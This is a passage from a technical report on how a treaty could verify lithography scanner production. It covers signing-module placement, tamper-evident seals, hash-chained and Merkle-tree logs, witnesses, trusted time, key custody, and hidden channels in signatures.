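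A module connected to the machine controller, the computer that runs the exposure, could record the time, dose and position of every field. To falsify the count of exposed fields, someone would then have to change the control software, which measured boot can reveal, or falsify the sensor signals before they reach the controller. Only the vendor could design this module, because only the vendor knows the controller. The fab would probably also have to print and measure test wafers before returning the scanner to production.

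A module inside the scanner would have access to more trade secrets than one placed anywhere else. Dose, focus and the small position corrections that align one layer with the next are among the settings a fab works hardest to find. The module could keep these settings inside and sign a shorter record containing only the machine's identity, a time, the number of fields, and perhaps whether the dose fell within a broad range. The host would want proof that the module sends nothing else, which is easier to provide if the output has a fixed length and the host can read it.

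A module at the sensor signs the measurement before anyone can alter it in the cable or the controller. Three quite different sensors or signals are plausible candidates for this.

The scanner sends the laser an electrical trigger signal for each pulse. The signal runs outside the optics, so engineers could tap it with little risk to the lenses. Its timing would reveal roughly how long each exposure took, but little about the pattern. However, a trigger is only a command to fire, and a host could route some triggers around the module through a second cable unless the tap is inside the laser's sealed electronics.

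The light-energy sensor measures the light itself. A host cannot safely falsify the reading that controls the dose, so it might leave that sensor alone and move a separate signing sensor away from the light, the scanner's version of the magnet trick. To prevent this, the signing circuit has to share one housing and one signal with the sensor that controls the dose. Installing it means opening the light path, which risks contamination and requires recalibration. The sensors also age under intense ultraviolet light, and every replacement needs a new pairing.

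Stage-position sensors show the wafer moving through the steps and scans of an exposure, which is hard to explain as anything but printing. They also produce far more data than the other sensors, and they reveal the layout of fields on the wafer, which gives some information about the size of the chip. The stage can repeat those motions with the laser off, so position data is best used alongside a measurement of light.

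| Where the module reads | What the host would have to falsify | Access and downtime | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host interface | The messages, with altered software or an imitation scanner | Outside the machine; little or no downtime | Product and job names |
| Machine controller | The control software or the incoming sensor signals | Vendor's design and engineers; likely requalification | Dose, focus and alignment data, unless the module filters them |
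| Laser trigger | The route of the trigger cable | Electronics only; probably a short stop | Timing of exposures |
| Light-energy sensor | The light that reaches the sensor | Light path open; cleaning and calibration | Dose |
| Stage position | The position signals, or real motion without light | Deep in the machine; vendor only | Field layout and chip size |

Signing speed shouldn't be the deciding factor. At full speed, the example scanner prints 19,200 fields an hour, or about five a second, and signing each one separately could strain an ordinary TPM. Signing one summary per wafer would require only one signature every 18 seconds.

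Modules in different positions can also support each other. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "composite device", such as a large network router in which each plug-in card attests to its own state and a lead card sends the combined evidence. A scanner could have a small signing circuit on the laser trigger and a larger module at the controller, and the larger module could compare the two counts before signing. These two positions would be a sensible starting point for existing machines because they avoid the optics. A new scanner could also sign the readings from its light-energy sensor.

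### Factory-fitted modules and retrofits

A vendor that builds the module into a new scanner can put the signing circuit inside the sensor's housing, calibrate both together, and issue the certificate before the host has access to the machine. But this covers only new machines, and the old ones would keep printing. At the 2025 rate of 89 immersion scanners a year, new deliveries to China would take almost four years to match the 343 the country may already have.

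The tachograph's history suggests that replacing old equipment can be slow. New vehicles needed the digital type from May 2006, but four years later only about a quarter of the fleet had it. The EU gave vehicles in international transport until 31 December 2024 to replace older tachographs with the second smart version, so a lorry with a 2006 device could legally keep it for more than 18 years.

A scanner retrofit would involve far fewer machines, but each stop would cause a much greater loss. The example scanner would lose 128 finished wafers for each day it was stopped. If the work took one day on each of 343 scanners, the lost output would equal that of one scanner idle for about 11 months. Fabs could avoid part of this loss by doing the work during planned maintenance. Finding people to do the work might be a bigger problem, because an American law that barred ASML's engineers from Chinese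 fabs would keep out the people who know how to open the machines.

In a retrofit, the host has also had the scanner for years and may already have altered its wiring or software. The module would then certify the altered state as normal. Inspectors would need to compare the scanner with the vendor's drawings and software list before sealing the module in place, and to check the module's count while timing real wafers.

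### Enclosures, seals and the IAEA's cameras

The module will spend years in a building that the host controls, so its casing matters as much as its key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody opened it. A tamper-responding enclosure erases the key when its sensors detect drilling, an opened lid or abnormal voltage. Birkholz and colleagues mention stronger attacks that a high-security device must resist, such as removing the chip's packaging, disturbing its power or clock to cause errors, and deducing the key from small changes in its power use.

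Erasing the key protects past and future records from forgery, but it also stops the log. A jolt during maintenance could trigger the erasure, and a host that wanted a gap in the log could trigger it deliberately and blame the engineers. The enclosure should therefore surround the module, its signing sensor and the cable between them, but not the parts that engineers service every month.

The IAEA has used this combination of sealed housings and signed data for decades. Its cameras watch stores of nuclear material, mostly without an inspector present. The agency sets the time between pictures so that nobody could remove a heavy container between two frames. Current cameras sign and encrypt images inside a protected housing that records attempts to open it, and they have batteries to keep working through a power cut. On a scanner, a similar camera could watch the module's panel, taking pictures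 at intervals shorter than the time needed to open and close the panel.

Like a tamper-evident enclosure, the agency's seals reveal an opening but do not prevent it. Inspectors have long used a metal cap seal with unique marks inside the cap. They photograph the marks before use, then later cut off the seal and compare the marks with the photograph at headquarters. Another type holds a fibre-optic cable whose ends form a random pattern of light when an inspector closes the seal, so the inspector can compare patterns on the spot. Electronic seals send light through a fibre loop and record the time of every opening. They would suit a scanner that engineers open legitimately, because an inspector could match each opening to a service visit.

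These protections don't stop a host from removing the equipment, as Iran has shown. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, where the IAEA had four cameras. Iran removed the cameras, and when inspectors examined them that September, one was destroyed and its data storage unit was missing, so there were no signed images to check. Iran also suggested that saboteurs might have used the cameras, which the agency rejected. In June 2022, during a wider dispute, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

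A scanner module has the same two problems. If it stores the only copy of its records, the host can lose that copy, so the module should send at least a signed summary abroad while the scanner is running. A host that fears spying or sabotage also has a reason to resist any device it cannot open, especially one attached to its most valuable machines.

### Trusting hardware that the other side built

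If the verifier builds the module, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter or a way to shut down the scanner. If the host builds it, the verifier may suspect a hidden way to sign false data. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, publish it, and examine random samples of the finished modules. The host would also limit how much data each module can send.

Publishing the design helps with crude backdoors but may not reveal a subtle one. In *Part III*, the last of their reports on building verifiable guarantees into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that states that distrust each other design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. They expect this to matter most for physical enclosures, where checking a finished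 design is harder than with software. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a root-of-trust chip, could provide a starting point for the other parts.

States that cannot work together could each supply part of the module. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes every output through two security chips, one from each of two blocs, and locks if their results differ. Each bloc also makes one of two nested enclosures. A scanner module built this way would still protect the records if one bloc's chip had a backdoor, as long as the blocs did not collude. However, it should flag a mismatch and keep running instead of locking, because otherwise either bloc could stop the scanner by making its own chip fail.

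Sampling addresses the possibility that somebody builds a bad module from a good design. If an attacker slips $n$ altered modules into a batch and examiners take apart a random fraction $p$, the chance of examining at least one altered module is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie propose sampling one device in 1,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 altered devices. That rate is reasonable for AI chips, which factories make by the million, but far too low for scanners. If 20 modules were altered, enough for a fairly large fab, the chance of catching any would be 2%. A 95% chance would require sampling about 14% of the modules. The makers could produce 400 modules, let the two sides pick 56 for destruction, and have 344 left for the 343 scanners. This is affordable because the modules cost little compared with a scanner. The calculation assumes that examiners recognise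 any altered module in the sample, which requires imaging the chips layer by layer.

Modules should also be assigned to scanners at random. Otherwise a host with one altered module could install it in the scanner whose activity it most wants to hide. After installation, inspectors would have to remove a few modules each year for dissection and replace them with new ones from the common stock.

Existing security chips have been broken, which is a reason to plan for some failures. Baker and colleagues report an expert's remark that researchers who got hold of such modules had always managed to break them, and cite a graduate student who defeated Intel's TPM in 2020 with a laptop, despite its security certification. Certification is still worthwhile, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (European Commission, 2016) requires it for the tachograph's recording unit and motion sensor.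 The regulation (European Union, 2016) also corrects the earlier mistake of issuing digital certificates with no expiry date. Recording units now have a normal life of 15 years, after which owners must replace them. Scanners can stay in use for longer than that, so engineers should be able to replace the module without rebuilding the machine, and the verifier should be able to cancel the key of any compromised module.

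## Keeping a signed log that shows deletion and replay

Signatures alone do not reveal that a host has deleted records, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have developed ways to detect such deletions, mostly to protect companies from intruders who break into a machine and edit its logs. Some of these methods assume that the attacker gains access only after logging has begun, but the host has access from the first day.

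Suppose the module writes one record for each exposure, with the machine's identity, the time, the wafer, the field and a broad range for the dose, and signs once per wafer. The example scanner would produce 368,640 records a day, or about 135 million a year. At an assumed 200 bytes each, a year's records would take up 27 GB. A year's records from all 343 scanners in the CTS estimate would total about 9 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

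### Numbering and chaining the records

The simplest improvement is to add a counter to the module, so that it numbers each record in sequence and signs the number along with the record. If the host deletes record 500, the numbers jump from 499 to 501. If the host presents last Tuesday's records as today's, the numbers repeat.

A hash chain goes further and lets one short value stand for the whole log. For each record, the module computes

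$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, n \,\|\, r_n)$$

where $r_n$ is the record, $n$ is its number, and $h_{n-1}$ is the value from the record before. This is much like the step by which a TPM updates its register. If the host changes the dose in record 500, $h_{500}$ comes out differently, and so does every later value. The host can recompute all of them, but it cannot sign the results.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each record before hashing it. Someone can then check that the chain is complete without being able to read the records, and the holder of the keys can release the contents of only some of them. A fab could let an inspector check a whole month's chain but read only one day's records.

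The host can still alter or delete the stored files. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, consider an attacker who controls a whole computer but cannot extract the secrets from its security hardware. They conclude that log tampering cannot be prevented, so they aim only to make it detectable. The chain also does not detect false or replayed sensor signals, because the module numbers and signs them like any others.

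### Changing the key so that a thief cannot rewrite the past

If someone steals the signing key, the thief can recompute the whole chain and sign it again. Bellare and Yee (2001) and Schneier and Kelsey limited the damage in similar ways, by having the machine keep replacing its key through a calculation that nobody can reverse. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, leaving out some labels, the steps for each record are

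$$z_n = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_n}(h_n), \qquad A_{n+1} = H(A_n)$$

Here $A_n$ is the secret key for record $n$, and $z_n$ is a tag, a code that anyone with the same key can check. After writing the tag, the machine computes the next key and permanently erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in after record 1,000 finds key 1,001 but cannot compute key 1,000 from it. In Bellare and Yee's version, as summarized in *EmLog* (2017), the machine changes its key at regular intervals instead of after every record.

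Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, so a verifier who accused a host of violating a treaty could have invented the evidence. A scanner module should instead use signatures, which the verifier can check with only a public key. Each night, for example, the module could generate a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. A thief who opened the module on Tuesday afternoon could rewrite Tuesday's records but not Monday's. The module has to keep its private keys in memory that it can fully erase, since flash storage often retains old copies.

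Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who controls the machine can make it write anything. They suggest that the log also record attempts to break into the machine. If the module's enclosure detects drilling, the module can record that and move to the next key before the attacker reaches the memory. The attacker then cannot alter the entry, but can still delete it along with everything after it.

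### Cutting off the newest records

Deleting the newest records is easier than deleting old ones, because no later record refers to them. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes the audit log of a biosecurity screening tool, notes that a valid chain stays valid when its newest records are removed, so a log with its end cut off looks just like a shorter log. The next record will reveal the cut, because its number and link will not match the shortened log. A host would therefore cut the log just before an inspection, or cut off the last week and report that the module had broken down.

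Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is for the machine to write a closing record and then erase its keys, so an attacker who deletes records cannot close the file again at an earlier point. A scanner module could close its file every midnight and start the next one with the last value of the old chain. A file from an earlier day that had lost its end would then also lack its closing record, so only the current day's file could be shortened without this check revealing it. If whole days were missing from the end of the log, the verifier would notice from the calendar.

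A newer approach is to keep one running tag for the whole log and overwrite it with each new record. An attacker who cuts off the end then has no tag that matches the shorter log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), which describes a fast logging system called Nitro, claims that such a design fully prevents truncation. This protects against an intruder who never saw the earlier tags. In a fab, however, the host could copy each tag as the module wrote it and later present an old log with its matching tag, so the running tag would help only if it never left the module.

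To detect the cut reliably, the verifier needs to know how long the log should be. It can ask the module, if the module still exists, or use a count and a hash that left the fab earlier. *BioFirewall* accepts a count and a hash kept elsewhere, and warns that one administrator who controls both the log and the checking program can rewrite everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a related criticism of Amazon's cloud logging service, whose protection depends on trusting Amazon and so fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The same criticism applies to a host, which is always a party to the dispute.

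### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a chain, the host has to supply the record and every later link. For a year of the example scanner's records, with 32-byte hashes, the proof would average about 2 GB. A Merkle tree reduces this to less than a kilobyte.

The best-known use of Merkle trees in logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree, the log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains:

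$$\text{leaf} = H(0 \,\|\, r), \qquad \text{node} = H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. Their example has seven records. The first six have the leaf hashes $a$ to $f$, and the seventh has $j$. Leaving out the 0s and 1s, the rest of the tree is

$$g = H(a,b), \quad h = H(c,d), \quad i = H(e,f), \quad k = H(g,h), \quad l = H(i,j), \quad \text{root} = H(k,l)$$

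Suppose an inspector has the root and wants to check the fourth record. The host hands over the record and three hashes, $c$, $g$ and $l$. The inspector hashes the record to get $d$, then combines $d$ with $c$ to get $h$, $h$ with $g$ to get $k$, and $k$ with $l$ to get a root. If this matches the inspector's copy, the record is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the contents of the other six records.

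A consistency proof shows that a longer log is a shorter one with records added at the end. Suppose the inspector recorded the root, $H(g,c)$, when the log had three records, and now has the root for seven. The host supplies $c$, $d$, $g$ and $l$. The inspector rebuilds the old root from $g$ and $c$, and the new root from all four. If both match the roots the inspector holds, the first three records are the same in both logs. A host that had changed one of those records could not find hashes that produce both roots.

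The number of hashes in a proof grows by about one each time the log doubles in size. The example scanner's 135 million records a year are just above $2^{27}$, so an inclusion proof needs at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 29. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach proposed essentially the same tree before Certificate Transparency. In their comparison on a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was in the log could take 800 MB with a hash chain and took 3 KB with their prototype. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, more than the roughly 1,460 a second that all 343 scanners together would average.

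The module can compute the next root from the top hashes of the tree's completed parts, at most 28 values for a year's log, so it does not need to store the whole tree. The host can keep the records on its own servers, which protects its secrets, and produce them when an inspector asks. The module should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because an exposure record has few possible values and an outsider could otherwise guess the contents by trying them all.

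An inspector can then check a log by sampling. If the host has lost or altered 1% of a year's records since the module signed the root, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample with its proofs comes to about 330 KB. The host must not know which records will be sampled until it is bound to the root. Alpay and Başaran (*Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, 2026) showed that in a system for checking the results of AI chips, an attacker who knew the random test in advance could pass off a result in which half the output was wrong. They fixed this by deriving the test from the result itself, so nobody could know the test before the result was final.

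A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking a log but adds no information from outside the fab. If the host has the signing key, it can build a false tree and prove that every record in it belongs there. Crosby and Wallach say that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log, and their design requires auditors to keep collecting signed roots and requesting consistency proofs.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

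A checkpoint is a few lines of text containing the number of records, the root, the time and the module's signature. Once a copy is outside the host's control, the host cannot delete or change any record made before that checkpoint.

But the host might give different checkpoints to different people. With a stolen key, it could keep two logs, showing the treaty body one with 3,000 passes and a rival state one with 3,840 for the same day. Each log would pass every test in the previous section. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and leave solving it to other work.

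One solution is for the readers to compare roots, which is easy if the treaty has only a few readers. Another is to use witnesses. In the open specifications for this kind of log, a witness is a server that checks each new checkpoint against the last one it saw from the same log. If the consistency proof holds, the witness adds its own signature, which *tlog cosignature* defines as a statement that it has verified the proof. A reader then trusts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures. According to *tlog witness*, a witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log, so a witness for 343 scanners would store 343 short notes.

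Treaty drafters would have to assume that the host influences some of the witnesses. Suppose the treaty appoints seven witnesses and requires five signatures. Any two groups of five share at least three witnesses. If the host controls two of the seven, it could get two conflicting versions of the log signed only if at least one honest witness signed both, and an honest witness would refuse. If the host's two witnesses refuse to sign anything, the other five are still enough. In general, protecting against $f$ dishonest witnesses that might sign conflicting versions or refuse to sign takes at least $3f+1$ witnesses.

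Scanners could also regularly write each other's latest chain values into their own logs, a method Schneier and Kelsey describe. To change Monday's records on one scanner, a host would then have to change every log that had copied a value from it since. This would add little protection within a single fab, where one host could attack all the modules, but more if the scanners belonged to different countries.

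### Resetting the module to an earlier state

A host might be able to reset the module without stealing its key. It could copy the module's memory at noon, print wafers until midnight, and then restore the noon copy. The module would have no record of anything after noon and would continue signing from the noon count, so the resulting log would have no missing numbers or broken links.

To prevent this, the module has to keep its count and latest hash inside the secure chip, where the host cannot copy them or write them back. Flash memory typically wears out after about 100,000 rewrites, and a counter that rewrote the same cell for every exposure would reach that number in under seven hours. The module could instead keep the count in battery-powered memory and save it to flash once an hour, with a small capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

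With outside checkpoints, a reset can hide only what happened since the last checkpoint, even if these protections fail. Each time the module starts, it could request the latest checkpoint from the witnesses. If their count is higher than the module's, somebody has reset the module. The host can block that request, but then the module's next checkpoint will conflict with the one the witnesses already hold.

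Accidental faults can cause the same symptoms as tampering. Blass and Noubir (2019), in *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, warn that crashes and subtle attacks can leave a system in an inconsistent state with inconclusive evidence, and propose a log encoding that can recover from crashes. A module should at least log every restart, with the count before and after, so that auditors can compare restarts with the fab's service records.

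When engineers replace a worn-out module, the new module's log should begin with the old module's last hash. Alpay and Başaran link the records of successive devices in this way, so a later device can only add to the history. For a scanner, inspectors should also take a final checkpoint from the old module before anyone disconnects it.

### Trusted time

A chain shows that record 500 came before record 501, but not when either was written. A verifier needs dates and times to count each month's production, compare the log with other meters, and notice a six-hour gap in the records. The timing methods below are standard in computer security. The clock figures are typical values, not measurements of any scanner part.

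The module should have its own clock and never take the time from the fab's network. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses up to about 20 seconds per million, which is 1.7 seconds a day or about 10 minutes a year. A host could speed it up or slow it down by heating or cooling the module, but even an error five times as large would be 9 seconds a day, half the time the example scanner takes to print a wafer. Stopping the clock is a more serious attack. If the battery dies, the module loses the date and should mark its records "time unknown" until it can get the time from outside.

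A server that the treaty body runs could sign the current time and send it to the module. The host cannot forge this message, but it can hold it for a day and then deliver it, which would make the module's clock a day slow. The module can prevent this by sending a fresh random number first and accepting only a reply that includes it. If it sends the number at time $a$ and receives the reply at time $b$, both on its own clock, and the reply gives the time as $T$, then the true time $t$ when the reply arrives satisfies

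$$T \le t \le T + (b - a)$$

apart from the tiny drift of the clock during the wait. A reply that takes two seconds sets the clock to within two seconds. If the host holds the reply for an hour, the module can see that it took an hour and reject it.

The verifier can also send the module a random number, as in remote attestation. The module writes the number into its log and signs it together with the current count and root, so it must have written any later records after the verifier sent the number. A checkpoint sets the latest possible date for the records before it, because a witness already holds their root. If a random number enters the log on Monday morning and a witness receives a checkpoint on Monday evening, the module must have written everything between them on Monday. This method does not show where the module is, since a host could relay the messages to another building.

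Heartbeats let the verifier tell an idle scanner from one whose module has stopped reporting. Every minute, the module writes a short record that it is running, even if the scanner has printed nothing, and sends a copy outside. This adds only 1,440 records a day, an increase of 0.4%. When heartbeats stop arriving, the verifier cannot tell immediately whether the network failed or somebody switched off the module, but it can check the log once the connection returns. If the log contains all the missing heartbeats, the module was running the whole time and the verifier has lost nothing. If it does not, the host has a gap to explain.

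| Method | What it proves | What a host that controls the connection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Module's own clock | Roughly how much time passed between records | Drain the battery; change the temperature slightly |
| Signed time with a random number | The time, to within the delay of the reply | Block the exchange, leaving the module on its own clock |
| Random number from the verifier | The module is running and has a particular history now | Refuse or delay the reply; relay it from another place |
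| Heartbeat | The module was running at that time, even if the scanner was idle | Stop the copies, but not the entries in the log |
| Checkpoint held by witnesses | Nobody has changed the records before it | Hold back the next one |

A host worried about spying may let data leave the fab but not enter it. Hardware can enforce this with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the fab end and only a receiver at the other. The fab can send heartbeats and checkpoints over such a link, but the verifier cannot send signed time or random numbers back. Instead, the host's staff could type in a random number that the treaty body publishes each day. If they entered it late, the records after it would be newer than the number suggests, but they could not enter it before it was published.

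### Carrying checkpoints by hand

Some hosts will refuse any connection. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can work without a network if couriers carry the messages on diskettes and someone reads a hash over the telephone. They estimated that the telephone message could be cut to 22 digits, 20 of them for the hash. They warned that a hash this short gives some protection against someone forging a message to match a particular one, but not against someone who can prepare two messages with the same hash in advance. Finding such a pair would take around ten billion attempts, which is easy for a modern computer. The full 32-byte hash is only 64 characters long, so a module could show it on a small screen or print it as a square barcode.

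The host can send the checkpoints to the witnesses itself, because it cannot alter them without breaking the signature. Its staff could photograph the screen every day, confirm that the message contains nothing secret, and email the picture. The treaty could count a missing picture as a gap. An inspector who visited once a month would read the latest checkpoint directly from the module and use a consistency proof to check it against the emailed ones.

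During the visit, the inspector could also type a new random number into the module. Any records that follow that number at the next visit must have been made in the month between visits. Records from before the last checkpoint are safe even if the module disappears the next day, but newer ones exist only in the fab, where the host might destroy them, as happened to the data from one of the IAEA's cameras at Karaj.

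### How often to send a checkpoint

The longer the interval between checkpoints, the more records the host could destroy before anyone outside has evidence of them. If the host had broken the module, it could also rewrite those records. The table covers the example scanner, with 30 passes per finished wafer and 30 days a month.

| Interval | Exposures between checkpoints | Passes | Finished wafers | Checkpoints a year from 343 scanners |
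|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 15,360 | 160 | 5.3 | 3 million |
| One day | 368,640 | 3,840 | 128 | 125,000 |
| One month | 11.1 million | 115,200 | 3,840 | 4,100 |

Three million checkpoints of 300 bytes each come to less than 1 GB a year, so bandwidth is no reason to choose a longer interval. The module could also send a hash of each record immediately after writing it. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes this for smart devices, which send one hash per log entry to a trusted party. The example scanner would send about 12 MB a day, but outsiders could see the timing of every exposure, which a fab would regard as secret. An hourly checkpoint reveals only the number of exposures in that hour.

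If the host destroyed the module's records, it would leave a gap and have to explain each loss, and it could not often use the same excuse. Rewriting the records with a stolen key leaves no gap, and a shorter interval helps less against this than it appears to from the table. A host that could falsify the log as the scanner ran could hide 5% of its exposures every hour, and the monthly total would be the same as if it had falsified the whole month's log at the end.

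A short interval between checkpoints forces the host to decide on its false figures early. With monthly checkpoints, it could wait until the last day, see that it was 300 wafers over its limit, and rewrite the month's log to fit both the limit and the readings of other meters. With hourly checkpoints, it would have to decide how much to hide before it knew whether it would exceed the limit or what the electricity meter would show. Hourly checkpoints are the sensible choice for fabs that allow an outgoing link. Elsewhere, the host could email one each day and an inspector could collect one each month.

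## Deciding who holds the signing keys

The module described so far generates its signing key internally and never releases it, so in principle nobody holds the key. In practice, whoever makes the module, signs the certificate that ties it to a scanner, or approves its software updates has the same power as a key holder. A dishonest maker could keep a copy of the key, a dishonest certifier could certify a key of its own, and a dishonest software signer could send an update that makes the module sign anything.

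A rival might also want to forge records of production that never happened, so that it could accuse the host of a violation.

### The candidates

The host is the easiest candidate to rule out as sole key holder, because it could sign false records. Its signature is still useful alongside another party's, since the host cannot easily disown a record it has signed. Whoever holds the keys, the host can block the system by disconnecting the module or turning inspectors away.

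The vendor knows the scanner best and already signs its software. But if it held the keys, it could forge records for every scanner it has made. The Dutch government could put legal pressure on ASML, and Beijing could do the same to a Chinese vendor. A vendor could also block the system by refusing to certify replacement modules, perhaps because a new export law forbade certifying them.

If the verifier is a rival state, it already has an interest in the result, so it could abuse the keys without anyone compelling it. It could forge evidence against the host, or withhold certificates for new modules and then complain that records were missing.

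An international agency has less reason to cheat, but its staff and money come from member states, which could put pressure on individual employees. It is also a single target for an attacker. In 1996 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the planned monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Their report, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, listed the network's international data centre as a potential single point of failure.

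Several parties could hold the keys jointly. If a signature needs any $m$ of $n$ parties, then

$$\text{parties needed to forge} = m, \qquad \text{parties needed to block} = n - m + 1$$

If both of two parties must sign, neither can forge alone, but either can block. If five of seven must sign, it takes five to forge and three to block. Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder and blocking easier, so a treaty should set the number separately for each kind of key. Blocking does little harm to daily records, because the module can write a record with whatever signatures it has and mark the missing one. Blocking certificates does more harm, because nobody can replace a broken module without them.

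Blocking can also happen before installation. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory distinguish certification, which assures the host that monitoring equipment is safe to admit, from authentication, which assures the monitoring side that it can trust the equipment. The host requires total confidence and the monitor "appropriate" confidence, and either can veto the equipment.

### Simmons's chained channels

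Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, spent years on a similar problem. A test-ban treaty might require sensors in a host state that could be testing nuclear weapons. The other side, which he called the monitor, needed to know that the host had not altered the data, and the host needed to know that the sensor was sending only the agreed data.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why simpler solutions were unsatisfactory. Suppose the sensor and the monitor share one secret key, and the sensor adds an expected pattern to each message before encrypting the whole. In his example, 16 zeros follow a 48-bit message, so a host that sends a random 64-bit code has one chance in 65,536 of producing an acceptable message. But the host cannot read what is leaving its territory. The monitor can give the host the key only after each message, because anyone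 who has the key can also forge messages, so the host has to trust the monitor until the key arrives.

With two-key encryption, the host doesn't have to wait to read the messages. The sensor encrypts each message with a private key, and the host has the matching decryption key from the start, so it can read every message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. However, if the monitor built the sensor and knows the private key, the monitor could invent a message, and a third country could not tell whether the host had cheated or the monitor had lied.

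In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons linked two or more authentication channels in a chain, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A message can be forged undetected only if all the parties collude, and none of the data has to be secret from anyone. No party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data, and an arbiter can be persuaded that the data is authentic.

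On a scanner, a chain of two could work as follows. The host and the verifier each supply a signing chip, and both chips receive the same count of fields from the same sensor. For a record $r$, the host's chip computes a signature $s_H$, and the verifier's chip then signs the record and the host's signature together:

$$s_H = \mathrm{Sign}_H(r), \qquad s_V = \mathrm{Sign}_V(r \,\|\, s_H)$$

Anyone with both public keys can check the signatures. The host would need the verifier's private key to lower the exposure count, and the verifier would need the host's to invent a violation. If a record with both signatures shows too many exposures, a third state can reason that it is either true or a joint forgery, and that the host had no motive to help incriminate itself. A treaty among more parties could add a signature from each.

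The host could try to disown a record by publishing its private key and claiming that anybody might have signed it. The verifier would still trust the record, because it knows that its own signature is genuine. A third state could rely on records that reached outside witnesses before the key became public. For later records it would have only the verifier's word, so the treaty should make each party responsible for its own key and treat deliberate publication as a violation.

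Simmons assumed that the data acquisition system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data, so his method does not protect against a false sensor signal. Each chip also needs to read the sensor directly, because if the verifier's chip got its count from the host's chip, the host could falsify the count.

### Hidden messages inside a signature

A host that can read every record might still be leaking secrets, because a signature can itself carry hidden data. Simmons, who discovered this, called it a subliminal channel.

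*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the idea to a system the United States was considering in 1978, which would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side would have needed signatures that the Americans could not forge. If the signatures could also carry ten hidden bits, enough to identify one silo among 1,000, an attacker would know where to aim.

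Parts of this history are uncertain. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, and that cost ended the plan. One of the blog's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with another missile. None of this affects the cryptography, which Simmons published.

His simplest example has two valid encrypted versions of every message. Both decrypt to the same text, so the host finds nothing wrong, but the sensor can use one version to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. Signatures give far more room. In a scheme invented by Taher ElGamal, the public values are a prime number $p$, a base $w$ and a key $k = w^u$, where $u$ is the private key. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$ and computes

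$$x = w^r \bmod p, \qquad y = \frac{m - ux}{r} \bmod (p-1)$$

The signature is the pair $x$ and $y$, which is valid if $w^m = k^x x^y \bmod p$. Nothing in that test reveals how the signer chose $r$. A dishonest module can therefore use a secret message in place of the random number, and an accomplice who knows $u$ can recover it:

$$r = \frac{m - ux}{y} \bmod (p-1)$$

For example, let $p = 23$, $w = 5$, $u = 6$ and $m = 15$, and let the secret be 7. The signature is $x = 17$ and $y = 19$, which passes the test because both sides equal 19. The accomplice calculates $(15 - 6 \times 17)/19$ modulo 22 and recovers the secret, 7.

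Simmons estimated in 1998 that each signature in popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. If the example scanner sent out one signature per wafer with 200 hidden bits in each, it could leak 96 KB a day, enough for many dose and focus settings. If only hourly checkpoints left the fab, the same method would leak 600 bytes a day, which is another reason to keep the individual records in the host's own storage.

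The host could reduce the risk further by requiring a scheme with exactly one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding, so that the module couldn't leak data through its choice of signature. A dishonest module could also leak data through the random numbers that protect records in a Merkle tree, by trying different ones until the root began with the bits to be sent. This leaks slowly because each extra bit doubles the work, but the host can prevent it by supplying the random numbers itself. The host would learn nothing new by doing so, because it already knows its own records.

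In the ElGamal example, anyone who can read the hidden message must have the private key, so they could also forge records. Ensuring that the verifier never has a copy of the module's key therefore helps both a host worried about spying and a third state worried about false accusations.

Some designs let the host remove data before release. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the "Red Box", a device under development for monitoring warheads. It checks that data comes from genuine sensors, signs it and passes it to the host, which can redact parts before forwarding the rest. The monitor can still confirm that what it receives is authentic. A fab could redact product names in the same way.

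Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, suggest signatures that only chosen recipients can verify for test-ban inspections. If scanner records were signed this way, a competitor could not confirm that leaked records were real, so they would be less useful to it. But a state outside the chosen group could not confirm a violation either, so these signatures suit routine records better than evidence for a dispute.

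### How the test-ban network manages its keys

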